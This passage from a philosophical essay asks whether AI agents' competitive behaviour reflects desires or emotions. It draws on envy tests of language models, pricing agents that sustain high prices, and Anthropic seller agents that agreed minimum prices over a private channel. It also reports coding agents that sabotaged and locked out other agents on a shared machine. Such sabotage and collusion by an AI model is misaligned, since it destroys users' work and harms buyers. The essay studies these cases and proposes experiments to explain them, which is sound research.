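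Willingness to sacrifice points could be a sign of envy, but some sacrifices are too large to be a sensible way of getting ahead. The third menu offers (5, 9), (4, 1), (1, −2) and (−3, −4). Llama 4 Maverick chose (−3, −4) and gave relative performance as its reason, which the paper describes as "pure envy". Yet (4, 1) would have given it seven more points and a lead of three instead of one. In the linear form, (−3, −4) is the best option only if $w$ is below −2, meaning the agent values taking a point from its peer more than twice as much as gaining one itself.

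A choice like that could reflect an extreme preference, but it could also be a mistake. In another conversation, which the paper lists among its examples of envious choices, a DeepSeek model chose (−3, −4) and wrote that this would leave its peer one point ahead. The DeepSeek model would actually have been ahead, because −3 is higher than −4.

*neuralFOMO* also asked the models to report their own envy. Each model went through seven scenes in a simulated workplace in which, for example, a colleague got all the credit for shared work or earned more for the same job. After each scene, the model rated its envy from 1 to 5. The prompt told it to reflect honestly in the first person and be "authentic, not corporate". Average envy ratings, divided by 5, were highest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.714) and Grok-3-mini (0.710). When a scene offered the model a leadership position, envy was on average 2.17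 points lower than at the start.

The researchers then adapted envy questionnaires designed for people by inserting the names of other models. One item described being eaten up inside when Claude-Haiku makes a better impression on users. Grok-3-mini replied that being outshone "frustrates me to no end". But in the points game, Grok-3-mini showed little sign of envy. On the third menu it always chose (5, 9), which left it four points behind its peer, and it dismissed the comparison as irrelevant.

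Grok-3-mini answered much as one would expect of a model asked to speak as a slighted employee, so its answers are weak evidence of what it will do when points are at stake. According to the paper, the models mostly denied any such tendencies when the researchers asked them directly, which also suggests that their answers depend on the role they infer from the prompt.

### Four explanations

An agent may attack another because it is following its prompt. This explanation fits the debates well, since the agents were told there could be only one winner, and it fits the choice of (4, 2) over (5, 7). It also covers an agent that follows an ordinary instruction too literally. The coding agents often treated the conflict as an obstacle to remove, whereas a person who had to convert a program and found two colleagues converting it into other languages would probably stop and ask someone.

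Prompts sometimes have effects their writers didn't intend. Fish and colleagues told some pricing agents that early profit was better than later profit, which should make a future price war seem less important. These agents' plans were instead 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, and their prices hardly changed.

A model may also be continuing a familiar kind of human story. Its training text presumably contains many accounts of office feuds, resentful employees and saboteurs who cover their tracks. A prompt that resembles the beginning of such a story can lead the model to continue it, even if the prompt contains no request for hostility. This is the most natural explanation of the envy questionnaire results. It may also explain some of the coding agents' behaviour, including their apologies, which are as familiar in these stories as sabotage. But almost any behaviour resembles some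 human story, so the explanation needs a test that it could fail.

Mistaken beliefs about the other agent are a third possibility, and the shared machine provides the clearest case. If someone really were trying to destroy a user's work, blocking them would be a reasonable response. On this account the agent's goal may be harmless, and the problem is that it has misjudged what the other agent is doing. Better information should then end the conflict. (The DeepSeek model's error was of a different kind, because it was wrong about the score rather than about its peer's intentions.)

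Finally, a model could have a stable preference for beating other agents. It would then give up something to beat them across many tasks and wordings, including ones that don't suggest a contest. The price agreements and the concessions to Rust are evidence against such a preference in the agents involved, but some models may still have one. On two of the three menus, Llama 4 Maverick became more punishing when it was behind. On the third, it switched to (5, 7), the option that gave its peer the most. All three menus came with the same competitive prompt.

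These explanations can work together. A prompt that mentions a rival may lead an agent to act out a story of rivalry, which may make it more likely to assume a hostile motive when another agent causes an accident. Of the four explanations, a competitive preference has the least support so far. The prompts explain most of the debate and points results, and the sabotage on the shared machine looks like an agent pursuing its task, with a false belief making its behavior worse.

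### How to separate the explanations

An experimenter could test all four by combining the shared machine with the method of resetting and implanting. They would take an episode in which two agents have incompatible tasks and save it at the moment when one has just found its work overwritten. They would then replay that moment many times, changing one thing at a time and recording whether that agent harms the other's work.

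The experimenter could give each agent its own machine, so that one agent's success no longer hinders the other. As in the fixed-payoff test, each agent could still damage the other's work but would gain nothing by doing so. The experimenter should also check that the agents understand that their tasks no longer conflict, since an agent that missed this might attack because it believes they still do.

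Another change would be to describe the situation in neutral terms. The files, permissions and tasks would stay the same, but the text would refer to "process 2" instead of a colleague and to "a changed file" instead of destroyed work. If the hostility comes from a familiar story, removing the cues for that story should reduce the hostility.

To test for mistaken beliefs, the experimenter would add a true statement to the agent's notes in some replays, such as "Process 2 has instructions to use Go and does not know about your task." Other replays would include a false statement that process 2 wants to stop the agent, or an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The irrelevant sentence provides a comparison that the pricing study lacked.

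The explanations predict different results:

| Main cause of the harm | Separate machines | Neutral retelling | True statement about the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the prompt | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Continuing a human story | May continue | Stops | May continue |
| Mistaken belief about the other agent | May continue | Continues | Stops |
| Stable preference for beating it | Continues | Continues | Continues |

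Results with the true statement would be the hardest to interpret, because the statement changes the story as well as the belief. A story about a feud becomes one about a misunderstanding, and misunderstandings usually end peacefully in human writing. The experimenter could reduce this problem by presenting the information as a dry log entry.

If the harm continued in every column, the experimenter could require the agent to give up one, two or five of its own points to take five from the other agent. The most it was willing to give up would provide an estimate of $w$. Repeating the test against a different model, and against a simple script with no goals, would show whether the agent targets competitors or just anything that has a score.

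Varying the wording of the tasks would also be important, because copies of a model tend to act alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a programming project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. A hundred replays of each of ten differently worded prompts would therefore be better evidence of a stable preference than a thousand replays of one prompt, which may show little more than how the model responds to that prompt.

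## What would make competitive behaviour a desire

An agent that kept harming its opponent through all of those changes would have a stable preference for beating it. Whether that amounts to wanting the opponent to lose depends on what a desire is, which philosophers disagree about. Three of their accounts have fairly definite implications for computer programs.

### Three accounts of desire

The most widely held account ties desire to action. The simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out, is that a creature desires something if it is disposed to act so as to bring it about. This definition is too broad, because a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but does not want to. Many defenders therefore say that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. If Janet wants a mango,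 for example, she will go to the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are.

Some philosophers think that wanting something takes more than being disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off, though he has no interest in hearing anything. The man is disposed to do whatever gets radios turned on, but it sounds odd to say that he wants them on.

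Timothy Schroeder ties desire to learning instead. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) describes three candidates for its essence: desires lead to action, satisfying them gives pleasure, and they open us to reward-based learning. He favours the last. On his account, a creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. In *In Praise of Desire* (2014), Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder say that to want something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward. In people, the system that does this releases dopamine and strengthens the tendencies that led to the reward. Schroeder treats action and pleasure as normal effects of desire but not part of what it is. This implies that a creature could want sunny days without being able to move or to enjoy the sun, which critics find hard to accept.

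According to Daniel Dennett, we can predict a thing's behaviour from its physics (the physical stance), from what it was built to do (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). He holds that if the intentional stance predicts a system well, the system really does have beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism.

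Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, give the example of a language-model agent in a simulated community whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. They argue that little besides this goal unifies the agent's many conversations during the day or explains why the party gradually took shape. They also point out that interpretationism and the action-based account differ mainly in emphasis, since both concern how an agent is disposed to act across many situations.

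### The accounts applied to three agents

Calvano and colleagues' pricing agent is disposed to cut its price after its competitor does. On the simplest action-based account, that alone would make it want to cut its price, just as the woman would want to stutter. The version with beliefs requires more. The entries in the agent's table are estimates of how much reward each price will bring, and someone could reasonably call them very limited beliefs. If so, the agent wants profit. But it has no estimates of its competitor's earnings, so it can't be disposed to do whatever it believes will reduce them.

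On Schroeder's account, the agent is a better candidate for having a desire than one might expect, because profit drives its learning. But the designer's code calculates the profit and passes it to the agent as a number, so whether the agent treats profit as a reward depends on whether we count that code as part of the agent. In people, the reward system is plainly part of the person. Awkwardly, the account also implies that the desire should vanish if the experimenter switches learning off, because profit then no longer drives anything, even though the agent will set exactly the same prices as before.

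On the intentional stance, the pricing agent wants profit and knows that undercutting brings retaliation. This description correctly predicts that the agent will usually keep its price high, but wrongly predicts that it will welcome a competitor's price rise. The design stance is better for cases like the second, because anyone can look up the agent's next price in its table.

In Leibo and colleagues' Gathering game, agents fired more when apples were scarce. One explanation is that each agent wanted apples and the other agent was taking them. But the agents that faced scarcity and those that faced plenty were trained separately. An agent that wanted apples and understood its situation would fire less as soon as apples became plentiful, whereas one with a habit of firing at anything in range would carry on, like Quinn's man who turns on every radio he finds off. Moving a trained agent from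 a game with few apples to one with many, with learning turned off, would help to show which kind of agent it is.

A language-model agent prompted to "get the lowest price you can" will make offers, cite competitors' prices, threaten to leave and perhaps lie, and it will change methods when one fails. This variety fits the action-based account much better than anything a pricing agent does. Even so, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) conclude in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the behaviour of language models in games is suggestive but not decisive evidence of beliefs and desires. On Schroeder's account, the low price is a poor candidate for something the model desires. The model usually learns nothing lasting from the negotiation, so getting a low price strengthens no tendency in it. Text prediction drove most of its learning, followed by ratings and completed tasks.

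| Account | Pricing agent | Gathering agent | Language-model agent told to get a low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action guided by belief | Wants profit, if table entries count as beliefs | Wants apples, if its estimates count as beliefs | Probably wants a low price while the prompt lasts |
| Reward-based learning | Wants profit while it is learning | Wants apples while it is learning | Does not want a low price |
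| Best prediction | Wants profit, near its usual prices | Wants apples, in conditions like those in training | Wants a low price |

The accounts differ most about the language model, and none of them implies that any of these agents wants its opponent to lose. Hughes and colleagues' envious agents, by contrast, were trained with a reward that fell when they were behind, which discouraged the behaviour that had put them there. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that a creature is averse to whatever it treats as a punishment. The envy coefficient, which seemed too simple to be envy, may therefore be enough for an aversion to being behind.

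### Does a trained agent want its reward?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent trained by reward does not necessarily want reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over the task when it can have only one. To count as one, an agent that has learned to fetch pizza would have to prefer reward without pizza to pizza without reward.

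His argument concerns what reward does in training. In the policy-gradient methods that he has in mind, the update after an action is roughly

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the agent's network and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to adjust those numbers to make the action more likely. The reward $R$ and the learning rate $\eta$ only set the size of the step. The agent need not see $R$ or represent it. After many such steps, the network contains whatever tendencies preceded high rewards, which may include seeking pizza, following the smell of pizza or turning left at the corner.

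Turner later added that the essay covers only policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* recounts the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest examples are agents that predict the reward from several plans and carry out the one with the highest predicted reward.

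The agents in the pricing and Gathering experiments fall between these cases. Both used Q-learning, which compares estimates of future reward but doesn't search through plans. Lewis and colleagues' bargaining agents were trained with a policy-gradient method, so Turner's argument applies to them directly, at least when they don't use look-ahead.

To apply Turner's test to a pricing agent, an experimenter could change the code so that a price of 1.50 earns a large reward but sells nothing. With learning off, the agent will keep charging 1.78, because its only input is the last round's prices and it can't detect the change. With learning on, it will sooner or later try 1.50, and after enough tries it will charge 1.50 all the time. The agent is therefore a reward optimizer over many rounds of learning, but not over a single choice.

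This result fits the distinction in *Two notions of a goal* between a success metric, which a process uses to evaluate outcomes, and a target state, which an agent acts to reach. Reward is a success metric for the training process, but the agent's target state can be completely unrelated to reward once training ends. We may find it natural to conflate the two because people keep learning throughout their lives.

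A trained agent might also have only habits and no desires. Patrick Butlin (2023) takes a position between this and full-blown desire, arguing that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those which search ahead using a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, he explains why he does not extend agency to systems trained by supervised learning, which imitate correct answers. Both kinds of system learn to produce different outputs for different inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the later benefits an output brings by affecting the inputs that follow.

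By this standard, Lewis and colleagues' agent with look-ahead comes closer to acting for a reason than a pricing agent does. It demanded worthless books because, in its simulated conversations, giving them up later led to a better deal. A pricing agent that punishes an undercut just looks up one row of a table. Their behavior suggests the opposite, because the pricing agent appears to be retaliating.

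### Harm as an end and harm as a means

An agent that wants its opponent to lose may want the loss for its own sake, which philosophers call an intrinsic desire, or only because the loss leads to something else, which makes the desire instrumental. A Gathering agent that wants its competitor out of the way so that it can collect more apples has, at most, an instrumental desire.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes "realizer" desires. Someone who wants to be tolerant may want to refrain from shouting at a noisy neighbour, and refraining is an instance of tolerance rather than a means to it. Similarly, a chess player's win and the opponent's loss are the same event, so the loss is not a means to the win. A player who wants to win therefore in some sense wants the opponent to lose, but may have no further interest in the opponent's misfortune. Much of the hostility that observers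 see in game-playing agents could be a realizer desire, if it is a desire at all.

An instrumental desire to cause harm should disappear once the agent learns that harm no longer increases its payoff. The fixed-payoff test relies on this, but habits complicate it. Rats that have learned to press a lever for food usually press less after experimenters make that food sickening, but rats with long practice often keep pressing. Habit can explain this without assuming that the rats value pressing for its own sake. Similarly, an agent that keeps attacking after its payoff becomes fixed may have a habit that once increased its payoff. To show that the agent wants the harm for its own sake, an experimenter would also have to show that it adopts new methods of causing harm when the old ones stop working.

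Hughes and colleagues' envious agents gained no apples when they destroyed another agent's supply, but they removed the gap between them. The other agent's loss may therefore have mattered only as a way to avoid being behind. An agent with a negative weight $w$ is a purer case, because its training rewarded the other agent's loss itself, however far ahead it was.

### Role-play and interpretation

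In *neuralFOMO*, Grok-3-mini described itself as envious but showed little envy when points were at stake. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that we should read such outputs as we read an actor's lines. We can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he mistook him for Claudius without attributing the mistake to the actor. But an actor has desires of his own behind the part, whereas the paper describes a dialogue agent as "role play all the way down", with no desires of its own behind the part.

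Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, a paper still in progress, compare several versions of this idea. On Shanahan and colleagues' version, the model simulates many possible characters at once, and each word it produces narrows the range, as in an improvised play. They apply this to a dialogue agent that has orders to sell cars for more than they are worth. If the true values are stored in the model and the agent misstates them, it behaves like a dishonest salesman, but only the character intends to deceive. (Berger and Dung add that Shanahan has since suggested that some dialogue agents may be best interpreted as having beliefs and desires.)

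Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend interpretationism in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* On their view, as Berger and Dung describe it, a system has the beliefs and desires that the best theory of its behaviour attributes to it. A theory is better if it predicts accurately, is precise and is easy to use. The questionnaire asked Grok-3-mini to speak as a slighted employee, so a theory on which the model wants to follow its instructions might predict both its envious answers and its indifferent choices. A theory that attributes envy to the model would predict only the answers. An interpretationist can therefore agree that the envy was an act and still hold that the model had a desire to do as it was asked.

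Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, on an interpretationist view, a system can have beliefs and desires without consciousness or special inner parts. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that we need the intentional stance for language models because their outputs are practically indistinguishable from people's. That reason is insufficient, because a recording of an angry man is also indistinguishable from an angry man for as long as it plays, yet we can explain the recording perfectly well from the design stance. The relevant test is whether the system's behaviour changes in the right way when its situation changes.

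Others reject the attribution altogether. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, a model that writes "I will undercut you" is not expressing a threat, even if it then lowers its price.

The two sides come closest to agreeing about characters that persist. David Chalmers argues that a model that never drops a character has that character's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and no longer merely plays it, because calling the behaviour a performance would add nothing to our predictions. A system has a quasi-belief or quasi-desire whenever its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief or desire, whether or not it really has one. It is unclear how persistent the character has to be, but the models' competitive behaviour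 in the debates and the points games varied a good deal with the set-up, so it doesn't seem persistent enough.

Berger and Dung propose to compare how strongly a behaviour responds to cues about character and to incentives. In the dispute over the shared machine, an experimenter could prompt one agent in the voice of a gentle librarian and another in the voice of a ruthless trader, with the same task and obstacles. Role-play would be the better explanation if the sabotage varied with the voice, whereas an agent whose sabotage depended on the obstacles would look more like something with a goal of its own. Berger and Dung also suggest looking inside the model to see whether the states that control the behaviour change whenever the character does. But they admit that a very good role-player is by definition hard to distinguish from an agent that really has the goal.

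Attributing a desire to compete requires specifying which entity has it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. The agents that fought over the shared machine were copies of the same model. If desires belong to the model, it wanted the program written in several different languages at once and was fighting itself. On Chalmers's view, there were three quasi-agents with conflicting quasi-desires, which describes the conflict much better. His view also implies that any hostility an agent develops in one conversation belongs to that conversation's entity and normally ends when the entity's memory does.

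Competitive behaviour can do damage even if it is all role-play. Shanahan and colleagues warn that an agent playing a character with an instinct for survival could cause at least as much harm as a real person under threat. But Berger and Dung expect role-played motives to be less robust, because the behaviour should stop when the model switches to a character without them.

### Are a model's preferences coherent?

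Attributing a desire to a model is useful only if its choices are consistent. If an agent prefers outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking of the three can reproduce those choices, so no desire with a fixed strength explains them. Decision theorists have shown that when an agent's choices, including choices between gambles, meet certain consistency conditions, one can infer from them how strongly it prefers each outcome.

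In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for this kind of order in language models. They wrote several hundred short descriptions of outcomes and asked each model again and again which of two outcomes it preferred. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome $i$ has an average value $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, and the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

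$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap in value into a probability. If one outcome is one unit more valuable than another and both have a spread of 0.7, the model chooses the more valuable one about 84 percent of the time. The formula fitted larger, more capable models better than smaller ones, and the larger models' choices contained fewer cycles. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow. Some of these values were disturbing, since certain models appeared to weigh the lives of people from different countries unequally.

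One reply is that the method helps to create the preferences it finds. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) showed that models' stated preferences shift with the format of the question. Forced choices are a particular problem, because the apparent ranking of lives largely disappeared when models could also answer that two outcomes were equal. The order of the options matters too. If a model always picks the first outcome, it will pick each one half the time when both orders are tested. Mazeika and colleagues score that pattern as indifference, which is reasonable, but it could equally mean that the model did not consider the outcomes at all.

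These objections weaken the claim about particular values more than the claim about coherence. A coherent ranking still needs an explanation, even if the strength of each preference depends on the wording. But coherence alone doesn't show that the ranking is the model's own. People broadly agree that losing a hand is worse than losing a glove, and a model that reproduces common human judgements will rank these losses in the same order.

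The choices that bear on competition look less consistent. On one menu in *neuralFOMO*, Llama 4 Maverick chose (−3, −4), which was the best of the four options only if the weight $w$ was below −2. On another menu, after being told that it was behind, it chose (5, 7), which requires a weight above about −0.2. No single weight fits both choices. Llama 4 Maverick might have a desire to win that is present only in some situations, but attributing such a flexible desire to it would help very little in predicting its choices.

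### A measure of goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned the idea behind the intentional stance into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They ask how much better we can predict an agent's actions if we assume that it is pursuing a given goal than if we assume that it acts at random. For one decision with $n$ possible actions, we can write their measure as

$$G = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p_\beta(a \mid s) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad p_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,u(s,a)}$$

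The function $u(s,a)$ gives the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ to an imagined agent with the proposed goal. The number $\beta$, which is zero or more in this example, sets how single-mindedly the imagined agent pursues that goal. At $\beta = 0$ it acts at random, and at very high values it always takes the best action. The measure uses whichever $\beta$ best predicts the real agent's actions, and the expectation averages over what the real agent does.

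Suppose an agent has two buttons. Neither changes its own payoff, but one takes five points from its opponent, and the experimenter keeps swapping the buttons' positions at random. The agent's proposed goal is to harm the opponent.

| What the agent does | Goal-directedness towards harm, in bits |
|---|---|
| Presses the harmful button every time | 1 |
| Presses it 9 times in 10 | 0.53 |
| Presses it 6 times in 10 | 0.03 |
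| Always presses the left button | 0 |

The second figure comes from $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5)$. The agent that always presses left harms its opponent half the time, so the goal of harming doesn't help predict which button it will press. The same agent would score a full bit if the proposed goal were to press the left button.

The measure is limited as evidence of desire mainly because it depends on the proposed goal. MacDermott and colleagues can also search a set of possible goals for the best fit, but if the set is large enough, some goal will fit any policy. A pricing agent scores perfectly on the goal of obeying its own table. The one-line program that breaks ties against the opponent also scores the full bit on the goal of harming the opponent, and Quinn's man would score equally well on the goal of turning on radios.

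The measure can't separate motives in a zero-sum game either. Goals with different weights $w$ below 1 are positive multiples of each other there, and scaling a goal by a positive constant only changes the best-fitting $\beta$, so they all get the same score. The score also describes the agent only in the situations tested, so a habit and a desire can get the same score until the situation changes. Scores are hard to compare across tasks because the maximum rises with the number of actions (with 15 prices, it is about 3.9 bits).

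### Can a group have a motive that no member has?

Two pricing agents that keep prices high behave as if they were working together, though neither has any interest in the other's profit. Someone might say that the pair wants high prices even if neither agent does. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit give conditions for taking such a claim seriously. On their account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it would have them be, and the capacity to act to make things match that specification. Both people and groups can meet these conditions.

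Their central argument is that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members. For example, suppose three sellers have agreed on a minimum price and suspect a fourth of breaking the agreement. They will start a price war only if the fourth seller went below the minimum, did so deliberately, and would stop if they retaliated.

| Seller | Went below the minimum? | Deliberate? | Would retaliation work? | Start a price war? |
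|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the sellers vote on every question, the group accepts all three conditions but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. To be consistent, the group can vote only on the conditions and act on the results, but it will then start a price war that every member thinks is unjustified. The intention to retaliate belongs to the group, and examining each member separately would not reveal it.

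Tacit price-fixing, in which sellers keep prices high without any agreement, is harder to attribute to a group motive. The best evidence for one is that pairs of pricing agents usually returned to their high prices after an experimenter disturbed them. But returning to a stable state doesn't require a motive, since a marble also returns to the bottom of a bowl. The pairs kept to a pattern and didn't pursue an aim. If they had wanted high joint profits, they should have raised their prices from around 1.78 towards 1.92, where joint profit is highest. They should also have accepted a forced price rise, which instead usually set off a price war. Their only means of forming a view about the market was for each agent to look up the last two prices in its own table.

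Anthropic's language-model sellers, which used a private channel to agree on minimum prices, come closer to having a group motive. They shared a record of their decisions and could revise it. Raising the wholesale price would be one test. A group that wanted to protect its margins would agree on a new minimum, whereas two pricing agents with learning switched off would carry on as before. When the language-model sellers had no channel, they still matched each other's prices through the public list. Each seller's own wish to avoid a price war is enough to explain this, so assuming a group motive would not improve the prediction.

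## What would make it an emotion

A person can want to beat an opponent without being angry or envious. Theories of emotion disagree about what anger or envy adds to a desire. This disagreement matters more for machines than for people, because in people the components of an emotion usually occur together.

A shopkeeper finds that the shop next door has cut its price. He thinks his neighbour has wronged him, his heart beats faster, he recognizes that he is angry, he is losing money, and the experience feels unpleasant. Each of the main theories of emotion treats a different part of this as essential.

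### What the theories require

According to appraisal theory, an emotion comes from evaluating an event against one's own concerns. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), a survey of 52 papers, explains that in this theory a person becomes angry when they judge that something harms their goals, hold someone responsible and feel at least some power to act. The shopkeeper's anger therefore depends on blame. If he learned that a faulty label printer had changed his neighbour's price, he should stop being angry, even though he would lose the same amount of money. Envy would depend on how he compares himself with his neighbour, regardless of who was to blame.

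Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents can't make the judgement that anger requires, because they can't tell a deliberate price cut from an accident. The coding agents that fought over a shared machine come closer, because they blamed each other for the interference and could lock each other out. But we lack evidence that this judgement, rather than the blocked task, led to the sabotage.

Other theories give the main role to the body. Antonio Damasio proposed that emotions result from bodily sensations, which tell an organism whether an event is good or bad for it. On a strict reading, a shopkeeper who blamed his neighbour without any bodily change would not be angry. Programs have no body, but robots can have a rough counterpart to bodily sensations. Moerland and colleagues describe a robot from 1998 that tracked internal variables such as energy, pain (which rose with collisions) and restlessness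 (which rose when it made no progress). Its designers derived fear from collisions and anger from restlessness. Any obstacle that kept this robot from making progress would make it "angry", whether it was a rival or a chair.

Edmund Rolls ties emotions to reward and punishment. As the survey describes his theory, emotions arise from events involving "primary reinforcers" such as taste, touch and pain, which set goals for survival and reproduction. Anger at a competitor would then be a state caused by the competitor taking or blocking something rewarding. This condition is easier for learning agents to meet than the others, since a designer can supply the reward. But the reward has to produce a state that affects what the agent does, and the points a designer awards have no connection with the agent's survival.

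According to Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain produces an emotion by using a learned concept, such as "fear", to make sense of signals from the body and the surroundings. Birch (2023) notes in *Emotionless animals?* that, on this theory, a creature without the concept of fear cannot be afraid. The concept is also abstract. Running from a bear feels and looks little like hesitating before stepping onto a comedy stage, but people group both as fear because both are responses to a threat, much as they group coins, banknotes and numbers on a screen as money.

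Anger at a rival would therefore need both bodily signals and a concept of anger to apply to them. A language model may well have the concept, since human text often describes anger, but it has no body to produce the signals. Many animals may have the signals but lack the concept. Birch doubts that even great apes have concepts as abstract and social as Barrett's theory requires. He prefers a version of the theory in which emotion concepts pick out real similarities between brain states, as the concept of citrus picks out real similarities between smells.

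In Jaak Panksepp's theory, the main one Barrett opposes, an emotion requires no concept. Panksepp held that all mammals share a few basic emotion circuits deep in the brain, including one for rage, and that electrically stimulating a circuit can trigger the behaviour that goes with it. On this view, the question for a machine would be whether any part of it does what the rage circuit does.

### Distress as a learning signal

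Engineers who build emotional agents often start from something simpler, the error signal that drives learning. A learning agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the total discounted reward it can expect from situation $s$. After each step, it compares what happened with what it expected:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$, $s'$ and $\gamma$ mean the same as in Q-learning. Suppose the agent expected 5, received no reward and ended up in a situation worth 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

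$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 2 - 5 = -3.2$$

Several models in the survey call a positive error happiness and a negative one unhappiness or distress. This has a technical advantage over equating happiness with the value estimate. If a designer added one point to every reward, every value would rise by 10 at this discount factor, and the agent would count as permanently happier without doing anything differently. The error would stay the same because the additions cancel out.

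*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) turns the idea into a general theory. In this theory, distress is the manifestation of a negative temporal difference error, and fear is the manifestation of a negative error that the agent anticipates. An agent therefore needs a model of the world that lets it imagine the loss before it can be afraid. Broekens gives the example of his wife holding on to his six-year-old son as the boy looks into a ravine. She is afraid because she can imagine him falling, but the boy can't imagine it and feels no fear.

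On this theory, a pricing agent could be distressed by a price war but never afraid of one, because it has no model to imagine one with. Lewis and colleagues' bargaining agent with look-ahead comes nearer to meeting the condition for fear, because it simulated the rest of the conversation before each message.

It's less clear what the word "distress" adds to the number −3.2. The algorithm uses the error to lower its estimate. With a learning rate of 0.15, the estimate falls from 5 to 4.52, so the same result next time produces an error of −2.72. After ten such updates the error has shrunk to about −0.63. This would all be true whatever we called the number. The label does suggest that an agent that keeps losing to the same opponent will stop being distressed as it comes to expect the loss. That prediction fits disappointment fairly well but resentment badly, because people often resent a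 loss they saw coming.

The error also cannot tell anger from other kinds of distress. In the earlier example of two shops, suppose a shop charges the high price and its competitor undercuts it. The shop expected a total of 40, but it earns 1 and moves into a situation worth 38:

$$\delta = 1 + 0.9 \times 38 - 40 = -4.8$$

The error has a size and a sign, but it isn't directed at anyone. It would also have been −4.8 if both shops had charged the high price and a burst pipe had cost this one 4.8. A shopkeeper might be upset on both days but would be angry with his neighbour on only one of them.

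Models that do define anger define it differently. In those that Moerland and colleagues survey, an agent may count as angry when it makes no progress, when its rewards are falling, or when it is hungry, homesick and full of energy. Only one of the definitions they compare involves other agents. In that one, an agent is angry when it cooperates and the others defect. This is the closest to anger at an opponent, though it doesn't depend on whether the others meant any harm.

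An emotion label is more informative when the signal has several functions. In one system, anger changes how randomly the agent chooses its actions and fear changes how fast it learns. In others, the "emotion" has no effect on the agent and only shows an observer how things are going. In another system, the designers trained two internal units to adjust how a robot moved. One unit responded to progress and control and made the robot go faster, while the other responded to pain and novelty and slowed it down. The designers named the units "happy" and "fear" only after seeing this behavior. These names are better evidence than names chosen in advance, because the units might not have matched any familiar emotion.

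Broekens claims that all emotions are manifestations of such errors, which does not imply that every error is an emotion. He defines emotions as positive or negative experiences grounded in bodily sensation, so a program without a body or experience has no emotions under his definition, however large its errors are. He also excludes rage, calling it a "proto-emotion", because he regards it as a hard-wired response that doesn't depend on evaluating an event. His theory therefore leaves out a state that observers of competing agents are especially likely to report.

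### Emotion vectors in a language model

A language model normally learns nothing lasting while it negotiates or plays, so an error signal can't explain its outbursts. Any emotion-like states it has must be in its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic.

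They began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. There were 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 per emotion. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and circumstances. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity. For each emotion $e$, they calculated

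$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}$$

where $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activity during the stories about that emotion and $\bar{h}$ is the average across all the emotions. Finally, they removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral dialogues. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activity that stands for one emotion concept.

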